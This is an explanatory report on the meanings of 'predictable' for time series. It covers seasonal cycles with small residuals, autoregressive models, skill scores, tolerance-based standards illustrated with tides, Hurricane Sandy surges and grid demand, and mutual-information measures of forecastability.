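# What it means for a phenomenon to be predictable: regular cycles, small variations and Fourier decomposition

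## The question and the vocabulary it needs

Predictability is how well a forecaster can say in advance what a quantity will be. Meteorologists, economists, engineers and statisticians all use the word, for series as different as rainfall, beer sales and electrical signals. *What can be forecast?*, the opening section of a forecasting textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, puts the time of tomorrow's sunrise, which forecasters can give very precisely, at one extreme and tomorrow's lottery numbers at the other. Between these extremes, predictability depends on factors such as how well people understand the causes and how much data they have.

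*What is predictability?*, a guest post by the climate scientists Tippett and DelSole on a blog about El Niño, describes a man who takes the same path on his walk every morning, with small variations. In everyday speech he is predictable. A climate scientist asks whether anyone can forecast how tomorrow's walk will differ from the usual path, and calls the walk unpredictable if the long-term average is the only forecast available. By that standard, a forecast that the sun will rise or that winter will be colder than summer earns no credit. So the first dispute is about whether the word "predictable" applies to a regular cycle with a little noise, even though both sides would make the same forecast for tomorrow's walk.

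The second dispute starts from Fourier decomposition, a technique for writing any finite record of evenly spaced measurements as a sum of sine waves. A sine wave is a smooth curve that repeats forever, and anyone who knows its height, its period and the point it has reached can extend it as far ahead as they like. *Fourier Methods I* (2018), a Carnegie Mellon University statistics lecture, describes the ambition of writing "anything, periodic or not, as a sum of periodic components". Its example adds two sine waves over 60 time steps, one that completes a single cycle and another, half as high, that completes three. The sum is a lopsided curve that resembles neither.

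The argument that every signal is predictable because it is a sum of predictable sine waves either contains a faulty step or uses "predictable" in a much weaker sense than it seems to. It implies that we can forecast any signal by forecasting each wave and adding up the results. Applied to ten years of weekly lottery draws, this method produces a forecast of next week's numbers. Everyday language is too loose to show whether the problem is a faulty step or the meaning of "predictable".

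### The parts of a time series

A *time series* is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at successive times. One example is *tempdub* (Chan and Ripley, 2020), a data set for the statistics language R that gives the average temperature in Dubuque, Iowa, for each month from January 1964 to December 1975. The first five values, in degrees Fahrenheit, are 24.7, 25.7, 30.6, 47.5 and 62.9.

Statisticians commonly treat such a series as the sum of three parts. *Introduction to Time Series and Forecasting* (Brockwell and Davis, 2002) calls this the classical decomposition. The *trend* is a slow change in level, like the growth of the US population from 1790 to 1990. The *cycle* is a pattern that repeats with a fixed, known period, like accidental deaths in the United States between 1973 and 1978, which were highest every July and lowest every February. The *residual* is what remains after subtracting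 the other two. *Summary of Monthly Normals 1991-2020* (2021), from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, gives Dubuque's average temperature as 18.8°F in January, 22.9°F in February and 35.2°F in March. Using those averages as the cycle, which is a rough choice because they come from a later period, gives residuals of +5.9, +2.8 and −4.6°F for the first three months of 1964. These are small compared with the 53°F difference between an average January and an average July. In this report, "micro-variation" means a residual that is small compared with the cycle.

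In this report, a "cycle" has a fixed period unless the text says otherwise. *Time series patterns*, from the same textbook as the sunrise example, instead calls a fixed calendar pattern "seasonal" and uses "cyclic" for rises and falls of no fixed length, such as booms and recessions.

The simplest model of a yearly cycle is a single cosine, which has the same shape as a sine wave but starts at its peak. In the lecture notes *Forecasting and Time Series*, Tebbs (2013) writes it as β cos(2πft + Φ). The amplitude β is how far the wave rises above and falls below its middle. The frequency f is the number of cycles per unit of time, so a yearly cycle in monthly data has f = 1/12. The constant Φ shifts the wave earlier or later and so sets its *phase*, the point the cycle has reached at a given moment. For example, Iowa and Argentina have yearly cycles with the same frequency but half a cycle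 apart in phase.

Few real cycles are a single cosine. Brockwell and Davis add a second wave, with a period of six months, to fit the accidental deaths data. One could instead use the twelve monthly averages, which assume nothing about the cycle's shape but require estimating twelve numbers rather than the three needed for a cosine and an overall average.

### Dependence from one value to the next

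The residuals may still contain a pattern after the trend and cycle are removed. *Autocorrelation* measures one kind of pattern. At lag h, it is the correlation between values of the series h steps apart. It lies between −1 and 1, and zero means the values have no linear relationship.

*White noise* is a series of uncorrelated values with mean zero and constant variance. Repeated tosses of a fair coin, scored +1 for heads and −1 for tails, are an example. The tosses are also independent, so, as Brockwell and Davis point out, knowing the past doesn't help predict the next toss. Independence is a stronger condition than lack of correlation, and in some white noise the values are uncorrelated but still depend on one another.

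Lake Huron's residuals are not white noise. Brockwell and Davis fit a straight line to the lake's level in each year from 1875 to 1972, which falls by about 0.024 feet a year, and find that the residuals stay on one side of the line for long stretches. A forecaster who expected next year's level to sit on the line would be wasting information. The model they try first is the *first-order autoregression*, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the last plus fresh noise:

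r(t) = φ r(t−1) + e(t)

Here e is white noise and the fraction φ lies between −1 and 1. For Lake Huron the estimate of φ is 0.791. The autocorrelation at lag h is φ to the power h, so it shrinks geometrically as the lag grows. The variance of r is the variance of e divided by 1 − φ². It is larger than the variance of e because r also includes some of the earlier noise. The model is convenient but often a bit too simple. When Brockwell and Davis let the lake's level depend on the two previous years, the variance of the leftover noise fell by a further 11%.

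A series is *stationary* when its statistical properties do not change with time. The working definition requires only a constant mean and a covariance between two values that depends only on the gap between them. White noise and the autoregression both meet this definition. A running total of coin tosses is not stationary, because its variance grows with every toss. *Stationarity and differencing*, another section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, explains that a series with a trend or a yearly cycle is not stationary either, because its likely value depends on when one looks. A series whose ups and downs have no fixed length can still be stationary, because nobody can tell beforehand where the peaks will fall.

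### The running example

One invented series will serve as the test case for every definition. It is a monthly temperature in degrees Celsius, with t counting months from a July:

x(t) = 10 + 10 cos(2πt/12) + r(t)

r(t) = 0.5 r(t−1) + e(t)

The cycle runs from 20 degrees in July down to 0 in January and passes through 10 in October and April. The residual r has a standard deviation of 2, and half of its value carries over to the next month. If July is 4 degrees above the cycle, the best guess is that August will be 2 degrees above it, September 1 degree and October half a degree. The noise e, which is new each month, scatters the actual temperatures around those guesses. The variance of e must be 3 for the residual to have a variance of 3 / (1 − 0.25) = 4. The noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, so about 95% of months fall within 4 degrees of the cycle.

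The variance of the cycle is the average squared distance from its midpoint over the twelve months. Those distances are 10, 8.7, 5, 0, 5, 8.7 and so on, and their squares average 50. The residual adds 4, so the total variance is 54, and the cycle makes up 50/54 of it, or 92.6%.

These proportions are realistic. In NOAA's figures for Dubuque, the monthly averages range from −7.3°C to 22.1°C, and the standard deviation around them averages about 2.1°C. By the same calculation, the cycle accounts for roughly 95% of the variance there. The invented residual is less realistic in having the same spread all year, since Dubuque's standard deviation is 1.0°C in June and 3.6°C in February.

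### Scoring a forecast

The *horizon*, or lead time, of a forecast is how far into the future it extends. Telephone networks need forecasts a few minutes ahead, and companies planning large investments need them years ahead. A phenomenon can be predictable at one horizon but not at another, so a claim of predictability is incomplete without a horizon.

The usual measure of accuracy is the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. Errors of 1, −2 and 3 degrees give (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. In the running example, a forecaster who always forecasts the cycle's value for the month has a mean squared error of 4, while one who always forecasts 10 degrees has a mean squared error of 54.

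On its own such a number says little, so forecasters compare it with the error of a *baseline*, some simple forecast that takes no skill. Climate lecture notes from ICTP, the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, suggest two. One is climatology, the long-run average for the place and, usually, the time of year. The other is persistence, which assumes that the latest value will simply continue. The score is then

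explained share = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast) / (mean squared error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Statisticians call this score R squared when the baseline is the overall average of the data.

The same forecast can score very differently against different baselines. For a forecaster who always names the cycle's value for the month, the explained share is 1 − 4/54, or 92.6%, when the baseline is the long-run average of 10 degrees. It is 77% when the baseline is persistence from one month to the next, which has a mean squared error of about 17.4. It is zero when the baseline is the average for that month, because the forecast and the baseline are then identical.

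A high R squared also needs careful interpretation. Tebbs fits one cosine to monthly US beer sales from 1980 to 1990 and gets an R squared of 0.86. According to the notes, a value near 1 does not show that the model is the best one available. The beer residuals are probably not white noise, so a better forecast may be possible. The 0.86 also measures only how well the curve fits the months Tebbs used to draw it, so its forecasting accuracy has to be tested on later months.

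### Variance by frequency

The *spectrum* of a series shows how its variance is divided among frequencies. In the running example, 50 of the 54 units of variance are at exactly one frequency, one cycle per twelve months. The other 4 units, which belong to the residual, are spread over all frequencies, with more at low frequencies because warm months tend to follow warm months. The slowest variations in the residual have nine times as much variance as the fastest. White noise has a flat spectrum and is named by analogy with white light, which mixes all colours.

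The spectrum is a second way of presenting the autocorrelations. As the Carnegie Mellon University lecture explains, the Wiener–Khinchin theorem shows that the spectrum is the Fourier transform of the autocovariance (the autocorrelation multiplied by the variance), so an estimate of one gives an estimate of the other. The raw estimate of the spectrum, called the periodogram, is the squared size of each wave in the observed record. Its individual values don't become less erratic as the record gets longer, so analysts smooth it across neighbouring frequencies.

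Sorting by frequency can separate a pattern from noise. Brockwell and Davis simulate 200 values of a slow cosine wave plus independent noise with half the wave's variance. Using all 200 values, they write the series as a sum of sine waves and discard all but the slowest 3.5% of the components. The result is close in shape to the original wave, with a somewhat smaller amplitude.

### Predictability and determinism

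Both disputes are easy to confuse with an older one about whether the future is already fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* calls a world deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that follows. Determinism is thus a property of the world, whereas predictability concerns what a forecaster can do with limited measurements and computing power. The entry concludes that for humans and other finite agents, the two are "simply not logically connected at all". The logistic map, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) uses as a model chaotic system, is deterministic but soon becomes unpredictable. Its rule repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with αx(1 − x). With α = 4, starting points of 0.300 and 0.301 lead after eight steps to about 0.45 and 0.72. Nothing in the rule is random,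 but a measurement error of one thousandth soon ruins the forecast. Conversely, new randomness enters the running example every month, yet the forecast that January will be colder than the previous July will almost never fail. Predictability also depends on information as well as laws. Tippett and DelSole note that a coin toss, normally unpredictable, becomes more predictable to someone with a high-speed camera, who can measure the coin's starting position and speed and compute the rest.

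## Predictable as accurate enough for a purpose

People usually call something predictable when they can forecast it well enough to act on. A neighbour who wants to meet the man on his morning walk needs to know only roughly where he will be at eight o'clock, and can work that out from his usual path. A photographer who has to focus a lens in advance needs to know the man's position to within a few centimetres, and for that purpose the same walk may be unpredictable.

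In this sense, a quantity is predictable at a given horizon if the forecast error stays within a *tolerance* X with probability at least P. The user of the forecast sets both X and P.

*NOS Standards for Evaluating Operational Nowcast and Forecast Hydrodynamic Model Systems* (Hess, Gross and colleagues, 2003) uses a rule of this form to decide whether the US National Ocean Service should release a computer forecast for a harbour. At least 90% of the water-level errors must be within 15 cm, a figure based on how much water ship pilots need under the keel. The tolerance for the time of high water is half an hour, to help captains choose when to arrive and leave. The standard also calls for the root mean square error (the square root of the mean squared error) but makes little use of it, partly because a percentage within tolerance is easier to explain to people without technical training.

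### How the verdict depends on the tolerance

In the running example, the calendar forecast is the cycle's value for the month, and its errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If the residual is normally distributed, the forecast is within 5 degrees (2.5 standard deviations) about 98.8% of the time, but within 1 degree (half a standard deviation) only about 38% of the time. With P set at 90%, the temperature is predictable for the first user and unpredictable for the second. It is predictable for any user whose tolerance is at least about 3.3 degrees. The horizon makes no difference here, because the calendar forecast is as accurate ten years ahead as one month ahead.

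Almost anything is predictable if the tolerance is wide enough. If a lottery draws a number from 1 to 49, a forecast of 25 with a tolerance of 24 is always correct, but no gambler can use it. The tolerance therefore has to depend on what the forecast is for.

Many decisions depend on a threshold, so the same residual can change the answer in one month but not in another. Suppose the question is whether a month's average temperature will be below freezing. The calendar forecast for November is 5 degrees, so the answer "no" is wrong only when the residual is below −5, which happens in about 0.6% of Novembers. In January the cycle is at 0 degrees, so the answer depends on whether the residual is positive or negative, and the calendar predicts it no better than a coin toss. Micro-variation therefore matters when the cycle is close to a threshold. It can also matter when the threshold is distant,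 if a usually small residual is occasionally large enough to reach it, as happens with coastal floods.

### Tides and storm surges

Tides are regular enough for tables to list them years ahead. They come from the gravity of the Moon and Sun, whose motions astronomers know very precisely. According to NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?*, the predicted height is an average level plus 37 cosine waves. The largest lunar wave peaks twice every 24 hours and 50 minutes, because the Moon moves along its orbit while the Earth turns and a given place needs the extra 50 minutes to catch up. The largest solar wave peaks twice every 24 hours. These two waves come into step about every fifteen days, which produces the especially large spring tides. The formula is

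h(t) = H₀ + Σ f H cos(at + (V₀ + u) − κ)

Here H₀ is the average level, and the sum runs over the 37 waves. Each wave has an average amplitude H and a speed a. The factor f adjusts the amplitude to the year of the prediction, V₀ + u is the wave's astronomical phase at the start, and κ is its local delay.

Astronomy gives the speed of each wave but not its local amplitude or delay. NOAA considers it infeasible to predict tides from the positions of the Moon and Sun alone, because too many local influences are uncertain or unknown. Analysts therefore fit each wave's amplitude H and delay κ to a record from a local tide gauge. Thirty days of data cover most of the lunar and solar cycles, and a year covers all 37 waves.

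The tables leave out the weather. During a storm, wind and low air pressure can raise the sea well above the predicted tide, a rise called the *storm surge*. Forecasters usually measure it as the residual, the observed level minus the predicted one. As SurgeWatch's *Skew Surge* explains, this residual also contains errors in the fitted waves and their timing. At a port where the tide rises and falls by 1.38 m, a tide that arrives half an hour late makes the table wrong by up to 17 cm midway between high and low water. To avoid timing errors, some researchers compare the highest observed level with the highest predicted level in each tidal cycle, even if the two occur at different times.

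That range of 1.38 m is the average at The Battery, at the southern tip of Manhattan, according to levels published by NOAA (2012). Hurricane Sandy reached the area in October 2012. Fanelli, Fanelli and Wolcott (2013), in *NOAA Water Level and Meteorological Data Report Hurricane Sandy*, recorded how far water levels departed from the tide predictions along the US east coast. The table gives their figures for four ports when the water was highest, in metres above the average of each day's lowest tide.

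| Port | Predicted tide | Observed level | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Battery, New York | 1.418 | 4.284 | 2.866 |
| Kings Point, New York | 1.758 | 4.361 | 2.603 |
| Boston, Massachusetts | 3.147 | 3.939 | 0.792 |
| Eastport, Maine | 5.925 | 6.293 | 0.368 |

These residuals come from an extreme storm, so they are much larger than the error on an ordinary day. Even so, the residual at Eastport was only 6% of the water's height. At The Battery it was twice the average tidal range, too large to count as a micro-variation during those hours.

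The National Weather Service uses a walkway between two ferry terminals at The Battery as its flood landmark, and water reaches it at 10.9 feet, or 3.32 m. The tide table's prediction of 1.42 m was almost two metres below that, but during Hurricane Sandy the water rose about three feet above the landmark. It poured over the sea walls of Lower Manhattan and filled the subway, as SCIPP's *Hurricane Sandy produces record-breaking storm surge* describes, and broke the previous record by more than four feet. An average high tide at The Battery reaches only 1.44 m, so flooding the walkway takes nearly two metres more, and a flood warning there depends on forecasting the surge.

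The tide still affects how bad the flood is. At Kings Point the surge peaked at 3.856 m, about three hours before the highest water. The tide must have been no higher than about half a metre when the surge peaked, or the water would have been highest then. If the same surge had peaked when the predicted tide was 1.758 m, the two would have added up to about 5.6 m, compared with the 4.36 m the water reached. The actual level might have differed somewhat from this sum, because tide and surge affect each other.

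Forecasters therefore need both the tide and the surge. VIMS, the Virginia Institute of Marine Science, forecasts water levels 36 hours ahead by adding the astronomical tide to a surge forecast from a model driven by predicted winds and air pressures. Forecasters can calculate the tide years ahead, but the surge forecast is only as good as the weather forecast it uses. The purpose also affects which quantity to forecast. The National Hurricane Center (2013) states its official surge forecasts as the depth of water above normally dry ground, because people on the coast understand that more easily than a height above a reference level.

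Sandy also shows a weakness in defining predictability by how often the error stays within a tolerance. The National Ocean Service's 90% target allows errors of more than 15 cm for up to 876 hours a year. A second target allows errors of more than 30 cm for 1% of the time in each direction, or about 87 hours a year, and a third limits any unbroken run of these larger errors to 24 hours. A tide table could meet all three targets in a year when a single 20-hour storm surge flooded the city. For flood warnings, a more useful measure is how often the forecast is right when the water is dangerously high, since accuracy over all hours mostly reflects calm weather.

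Assuming that errors are normally distributed would hide the danger further. If 90% of them were within 15 cm, their standard deviation would be about 9 cm, and the residual at The Battery would be more than 30 standard deviations from zero. Under a normal distribution, an error that large would practically never happen. Hess and colleagues warn that real water-level errors cannot be expected to follow that distribution.

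The standard was written for ship pilots, who worry about water that is lower than forecast because their ships can run aground. It therefore has a separate, stricter limit for cases where a model wrongly forecasts high water and the plain tide table would have been closer. The danger also exists at The Battery, where the lowest level on record is 1.31 m below the average of each day's lowest tide.

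### Electricity demand

Electricity demand has a daily and a weekly pattern that anyone can describe in advance. In Great Britain in October 2025, demand was lowest before dawn on a Sunday, at 15.2 gigawatts (GW), and highest at about six in the evening on a Monday, at 37.9 GW. The *Monthly Incentives October 2025 Report* (2025) from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid, gives these figures and the errors of NESO's own forecasts. The average error of the day-ahead forecast was 0.711 GW, or about 2% to 5% of demand, depending on the hour. The largest error was 3.8 GW.

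That is very accurate for someone deciding when to run a factory cheaply. The grid operator has a harder task because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. It must cover a shortfall of 3.8 GW even if that is a modest share of the total, and NESO keeps spare capacity ready for such gaps. Reserve and rapid response cost about £64 million that October, although they also cover sudden power station failures. Watt-Logic, a blog critical of NESO, points out that the published errors are half-hour averages, so errors over one or five minutes could be larger.

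Most of the error in demand forecasts comes from the weather. Solar panels on homes and businesses reduce demand on the national grid, so forecasting cloud wrongly makes the demand forecast wrong too. On the three worst days of October 2025, errors in solar forecasts were a major cause, and changes in the weather forecast regularly moved expected solar output by more than 3 GW within a day.

Solar power has also changed the daily cycle. NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) shows that the lowest demand of the month came shortly before noon on a Sunday, when solar output was very high. The average forecast error that month was 0.813 GW, compared with 0.525 GW for the previous five Julys, and NESO blames the increase on computer problems as well as the weather. Football World Cup matches visibly changed demand at half-time and full-time but had little effect on overall accuracy. A familiar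 cycle can therefore become harder to predict even when the user and the error they can tolerate stay the same.

### Clocks and clouds

In his 1965 lecture *Of Clouds and Clocks*, the philosopher Karl Popper compared orderly systems to clocks and disorderly ones to clouds. Lehrer, in *clouds not clocks*, says Popper divided the world into these two categories. Klaas (2023), in *How predictable are humans?*, instead describes a spectrum, with the planets at the clock end, the seasons near them, and a swarm of gnats at the cloud end. An energetic puppy is closer to the cloud end than an old dog.

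Much of the contrast between clocks and clouds depends on how much error is tolerable. A swarm of gnats that hovers over the same pond all evening is predictable to within a few metres, though nobody can predict one gnat's position to within a centimetre. A wristwatch is predictable to within a few seconds but not to within a millionth of a second. The water level at The Battery is predictable enough for planning a walk on the beach but not for protecting the subway. A phenomenon's place on Popper's spectrum therefore means little without a stated tolerance and a time horizon.

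Systems differ in how much more accurately one must measure them to predict further ahead. If a clock runs fast by a constant second a day, its error grows in proportion to time, so measuring its rate twice as accurately doubles the period over which one can correct its reading to within a given tolerance. In the chaotic logistic map with α = 4, a small error doubles on average at every step. Halving the error in the starting value therefore extends the forecast by only about one step, and ten extra steps require a measurement about a thousand times as accurate. With independent coin tosses, knowing the past results more accurately doesn't improve the forecast at all. These differences in how systems behave remain whatever tolerance one chooses, but they don't settle whether a particular forecast is good enough, since a chaotic system may be predictable for as long as a user needs and a clock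 may be too inaccurate for a physicist.

Klaas also argues that what is most predictable is often least important. We can assume that a restaurant table is easier to get at five on a Tuesday than at seven on a Saturday, but we fail to foresee recessions and revolutions. The surge at The Battery fits this argument. But at Eastport, a predicted tide of almost six metres matters a great deal to anyone mooring a boat. It seems unimportant only because people have already built their harbours and schedules around it. The regular part of a phenomenon can affect people's lives more than the residual does, even when the residual causes most of the surprises.

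### Quantities that hardly change

One objection is that this sense makes nearly constant quantities trivially predictable. Seawater near a port has almost the same density every day, so a forecaster who always gives the average will be within 5% of the truth. It seems odd to call this a successful prediction when it takes no knowledge of currents, rivers or weather.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because a quantity can be nearly constant by everyday standards and still vary too much for the people who use it. Water density is an example. It determines how deep a ship sits, and harbour pilots want to know that depth to within 7.5 cm. For a ship that sits 15.25 m deep, about the largest in service when Hess and colleagues wrote, the density forecast must therefore be accurate to within 0.5%. Fresh water is about 2.5% less dense than seawater, so the same ship would sit roughly 38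 cm deeper in a river than at sea, five times the pilots' tolerance. Near a river mouth, always forecasting the average density could be far too inaccurate for pilots.

The frequency of Britain's electricity grid is another example. Operators hold it close to 50 hertz, and NESO reports any departure of more than 0.3 hertz, or 0.6%, that lasts over a minute. A forecast that tomorrow's frequency will be within 10% of 50 hertz would therefore be useless to NESO.

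Sometimes a constant forecast is accurate enough for its users. Its accuracy is then no evidence of skill, as the objection says, but the users still have what they need. A pilot in a port where the density never varies by more than 0.1% can load the ship with confidence, and gains nothing if the forecast becomes harder to make. Judging the forecaster's skill requires comparing the forecast with a baseline.

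A more serious danger is that forecasters will choose a tolerance their forecasts already meet. Hess and colleagues guard against this by basing their standards on what users need, which they say "are not influenced by the model's capabilities". Yet the same document lets a review team grant waivers and change the accuracy requirements in light of what current models can do. This may be reasonable in practice, since a slightly substandard forecast can still be better than none. But if the team adjusts the tolerance to fit the model, meeting it no longer shows that the water level is predictable enough for a pilot.

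## Predictable as dependent on what has been observed

Most people call a fair coin toss unpredictable, even though "50% heads" is a correct forecast. Over a thousand tosses, about half will come up heads. The toss is unpredictable because the forecast never changes: nothing that people normally see before a toss makes heads any more or less likely than it was the time before. Tippett and DelSole point out that the use of probabilities can't be the reason, since weather forecasters use them every day.

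They treat rain in the same way. In April, the best forecast for a July 4th picnic in Nyack, New York, is a 33% chance of rain, because it rained there on a third of July 4ths between 1991 and 2020. The forecast was the same the previous April. In this sense the rain is unpredictable in April, although a 33% chance is reason enough to plan an indoor alternative.

### Forecast and climatological distributions

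The definition compares two sets of probabilities. The *forecast distribution*, p(y | o), gives the probability of each future value y after the forecaster has seen the observations o. The *climatological distribution*, p(y), gives the probabilities without recent observations, usually for a given date and hour. A quantity is unpredictable from a set of observations if it is independent of them, meaning that the two distributions are equal whatever the observations are. If the distributions differ for at least some observations, the quantity is predictable to some degree.

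In the running example, the climatological distribution for August is a bell curve centred on 18.7 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose that July was 24 degrees, 4 above the cycle. The forecast distribution for August is then centred on 20.7 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.73. The chance that August will be warmer than 20.7 degrees has risen from 16% to 50%, so August is predictable from July. Even an exactly average July is informative, because it reduces the standard deviation to 1.73 while leaving the centre at 18.7 degrees.

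The climatological distribution for August already includes the seasonal cycle, so a forecaster gets no credit for knowing that August is warm. Climate scientists use a separate term, forced predictability, for changes in the climatological distribution itself.

### Measuring the difference

The definition so far only separates predictable phenomena from unpredictable ones. To measure how predictable a phenomenon is, one can score both distributions and see how much the observations improve the score. The usual score is *logarithmic loss*. If a forecaster gave probability q to the outcome that occurred, the loss is −ln q, measured in nats. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, 50% gives 0.69 and 1% gives 4.6.

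Statisticians call a loss *proper* if forecasters can expect the lowest loss by stating the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 80% should expect the lowest loss from saying 80%. Logarithmic loss is one of many proper losses. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) derives a proper loss from each of a wide class of measures of uncertainty.

A small example shows how the gain works out. Suppose that half of all days in a town are wet, and that each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. A forecaster who ignores the previous day does best by always giving the climatological distribution, and the average loss is then the *entropy* of the outcome:

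H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

In the town this is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A forecaster who looks at the previous day's weather and gives the true forecast distribution has the average loss

H(Y | O) = −Σ p(o) Σ p(y | o) ln p(y | o)

The loss is 0.223 on the 80% of days when the weather repeats and 1.609 on the rest, for an average of 0.500 nats.

No other use of the same observations can do better. If the forecaster gives some other distribution q(y | o), the average extra loss after observation o is

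Σ p(y | o) ln [ p(y | o) / q(y | o) ]

This quantity is the *relative entropy* of the two distributions. It is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1, so the same sum with the fraction inverted is at most Σ q − Σ p = 1 − 1 = 0. In the town, a forecaster who says 95% instead of 80% has an average loss of 0.640 nats and loses almost three quarters of the possible gain. One who says 99% has an average loss of 0.929 nats and would do better to ignore the previous day.

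The largest possible gain over a forecast that ignores the observations is therefore

I(Y; O) = H(Y) − H(Y | O)

This is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the observations. In the town it is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats, so the typical probability given to the actual outcome (its geometric mean) rises from 50% to 61%. Mutual information is zero exactly when the forecast and climatological distributions are always equal, which agrees with the definition of unpredictability. DelSole established the identity for climate prediction in 2004, according to Catt (2026), whose *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* develops its consequences for other kinds of forecasting.

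The identity holds exactly only for logarithmic loss, so the choice of loss needs a justification. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) derives one from the requirement that discarding details of the outcome unrelated to the observations should not make the observations seem more valuable. Up to a constant factor, logarithmic loss gives the only measure of benefit that meets this requirement.

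Mutual information also detects patterns that the explained share misses. For example, a series might take the values +1, −1, +3 or −3. A coin toss decides the sign each day, and the size has a 90% chance of staying the same as the day before. The values are uncorrelated, and the best single-number forecast is always zero, so the explained share is zero. But after a +3 or −3, a large move in one direction or the other is much more likely than usual, which could matter a great deal to someone deciding how much cash to hold in reserve. The mutual information is 0.37 nats.

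### How predictability changes with the horizon

Catt calculates the mutual information separately for each horizon h and calls the resulting curve, F(h), a forecastability profile. For the first-order autoregression it has a simple formula. The value h steps ahead is φ^h times the latest value, plus noise that has yet to arrive. The forecaster knows the first part, so the fraction of the variance that remains uncertain is 1 − φ^(2h). The entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. Subtracting the two entropies removes the constant:

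F(h) = −½ ln(1 − φ^(2h))

The running example's residual has φ = 0.5, so the formula gives 0.144 nats at one month, 0.032 at two and 0.008 at three. Over the same months, the standard deviation of the forecast distribution rises from 1.73 to 1.94 and then 1.98 degrees, compared with a climatological value of 2. By this measure the temperature is almost unpredictable after a season, although the calendar forecast loses no accuracy. The residuals of Lake Huron's level stay correlated for longer. With the estimated φ of 0.791, the formula gives 0.49 nats one year ahead and still 0.05 nats after five years.

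These figures are averages over all possible observations. The relative entropy between the forecast and climatological distributions for August is 0.52 nats when July was 4 degrees above the cycle, but only 0.02 when July was exactly average. So a forecaster can say much more in some years than in others, and the average of 0.144 doesn't describe either kind of year very well.

If the distributions are normal and the baseline is the climatological average, the profile F(h) equals −½ ln(1 − explained share), so the two measures contain the same information and rank series in the same order. The explained share at horizon h is φ^(2h), which is 25% at one month in the running example.

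### Predictability that vanishes and returns

Predictability need not fade steadily with the horizon. Catt's example is a monthly series with two kinds of memory:

Y(t) = 0.5 Y(t−1) + 0.8 Y(t−12) − 0.4 Y(t−13) + e(t)

Half of any departure carries over to the next month, and 80% of it returns in the same month of the next year. The third term removes the overlap between these two effects, which would otherwise count twice. Unlike the running example, this series has no fixed calendar pattern. A high March makes the next March likely to be high, but over the years the pattern fades and a new one replaces it. The climatological distribution is therefore the same for every month.

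If the forecaster knows only the latest value, F(h) is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the autocorrelation at lag h. F(h) is about 0.50 at one month, 0.03 at six, 0.80 at twelve and 0.64 at twenty-four. The latest value is therefore almost useless for predicting the series six months ahead, but quite useful for predicting it a year ahead. Anyone who stopped checking at the first horizon with almost no predictability would miss the later rise.

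The table compares that forecaster with one who has kept the latest thirteen months, the only past values that matter in this model. The figures are in nats and follow from the model's equation. Catt's figures for the latest value alone are slightly lower at twelve and twenty-four months (0.49 and 0.25), and these don't match the paper's own formula.

| Horizon | Latest value only | Latest thirteen months |
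|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| 6 months | 0.0004 | 0.51 |
| 12 months | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 24 months | 0.26 | 0.26 |

With thirteen months of data, the gap at six months disappears, because a forecaster in March who wants to predict September has last September's value in the record. In the calculation, the older months more than quadruple the predictability one month ahead and add practically nothing twelve months ahead, where the latest value already comes from the right time of year. Catt suggests the opposite, that the older months add little at short horizons and a lot at yearly ones.

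If the forecaster has the entire past of a stationary series, predictability can't increase as the forecast reaches further ahead. Forecasting March from a record that ends in January can't be easier than forecasting it from a record that ends in February, because the longer record contains the shorter one. Since the series is stationary, the same holds for every month, so F(2) is at most F(1), F(3) is at most F(2), and so on. If predictability falls and then rises again, the forecaster is missing something from the past that would have helped.

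### The same event with different information

We therefore can't fully explain how something is predictable without saying what the forecaster can observe. Physicists regard a coin toss, for example, as a deterministic process that only seems random. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) recorded 350,757 tosses by 48 people to test a physical model in which a slight wobble keeps the starting side up for more of the flight, so the coin lands on that side about 51% of the time.

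The coins came up heads on 50.0% of tosses and landed on their starting side on 50.8%. The toss is very slightly predictable to an observer who can see the starting side, with a mutual information of about 0.0001 nats, but unpredictable to one who can't. Participants started each toss from the side on which the last one had landed, so in their data the previous result also helped predict the next.

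Knowing who is tossing the coin also helps to predict how it lands. The share of same-side landings ranged from 48.7% for one person to 60.1% for another, for whom the mutual information between the starting side and the landing side was about 0.02 nats. The bias seemed to shrink with practice, and Bartoš and colleagues think that about 10,000 tosses might be enough to remove it, although they can't rule out that tiredness or loss of attention caused the decrease. An observer with a high-speed camera could predict the landing side far better, up to a limit of 0.693 nats, which is the whole entropy of a fair coin.

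Extra observations can't lower the mutual information, because the forecaster can ignore them. Summarising the observations, for example by replacing a year of daily temperatures with their average, may lose information and can't add any. Outside information can also make a series predictable at more horizons. In an invented example of Catt's, a seasonal series is predictable at seven horizons, from one to four months and from eleven to thirteen. Adding an indicator correlated with the series six to eight months later raises the number to ten.

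The rules concern the true probabilities, which forecasters have to estimate from limited data. With many variables and a short record, the estimate of mutual information becomes unreliable, so Catt advises using at most three past values and at least 200 observations. Within these limits, the measure seems to work in practice. Catt reports a companion study of more than 42,000 series, which estimated mutual information from the earlier part of each series and compared it with the errors of forecasts of the later part. In five of the six groups, which covered a range of measurement intervals, the rank correlation between mutual information and forecast error was between −0.41 and −0.72. Series with more mutual information tended to have smaller errors, but the relationship was far from exact.

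Forecasters also work with imperfect models, which makes failed forecasts hard to interpret. *Predictability and Information Theory. Part II*, the sequel to DelSole's 2004 paper, uses standard inequalities to show that the mutual information between a set of imperfect forecasts and the outcomes can't exceed the predictability of the real system. The system must therefore be predictable if the forecasts have skill, but it may also be predictable if they have none, because the model may be at fault.

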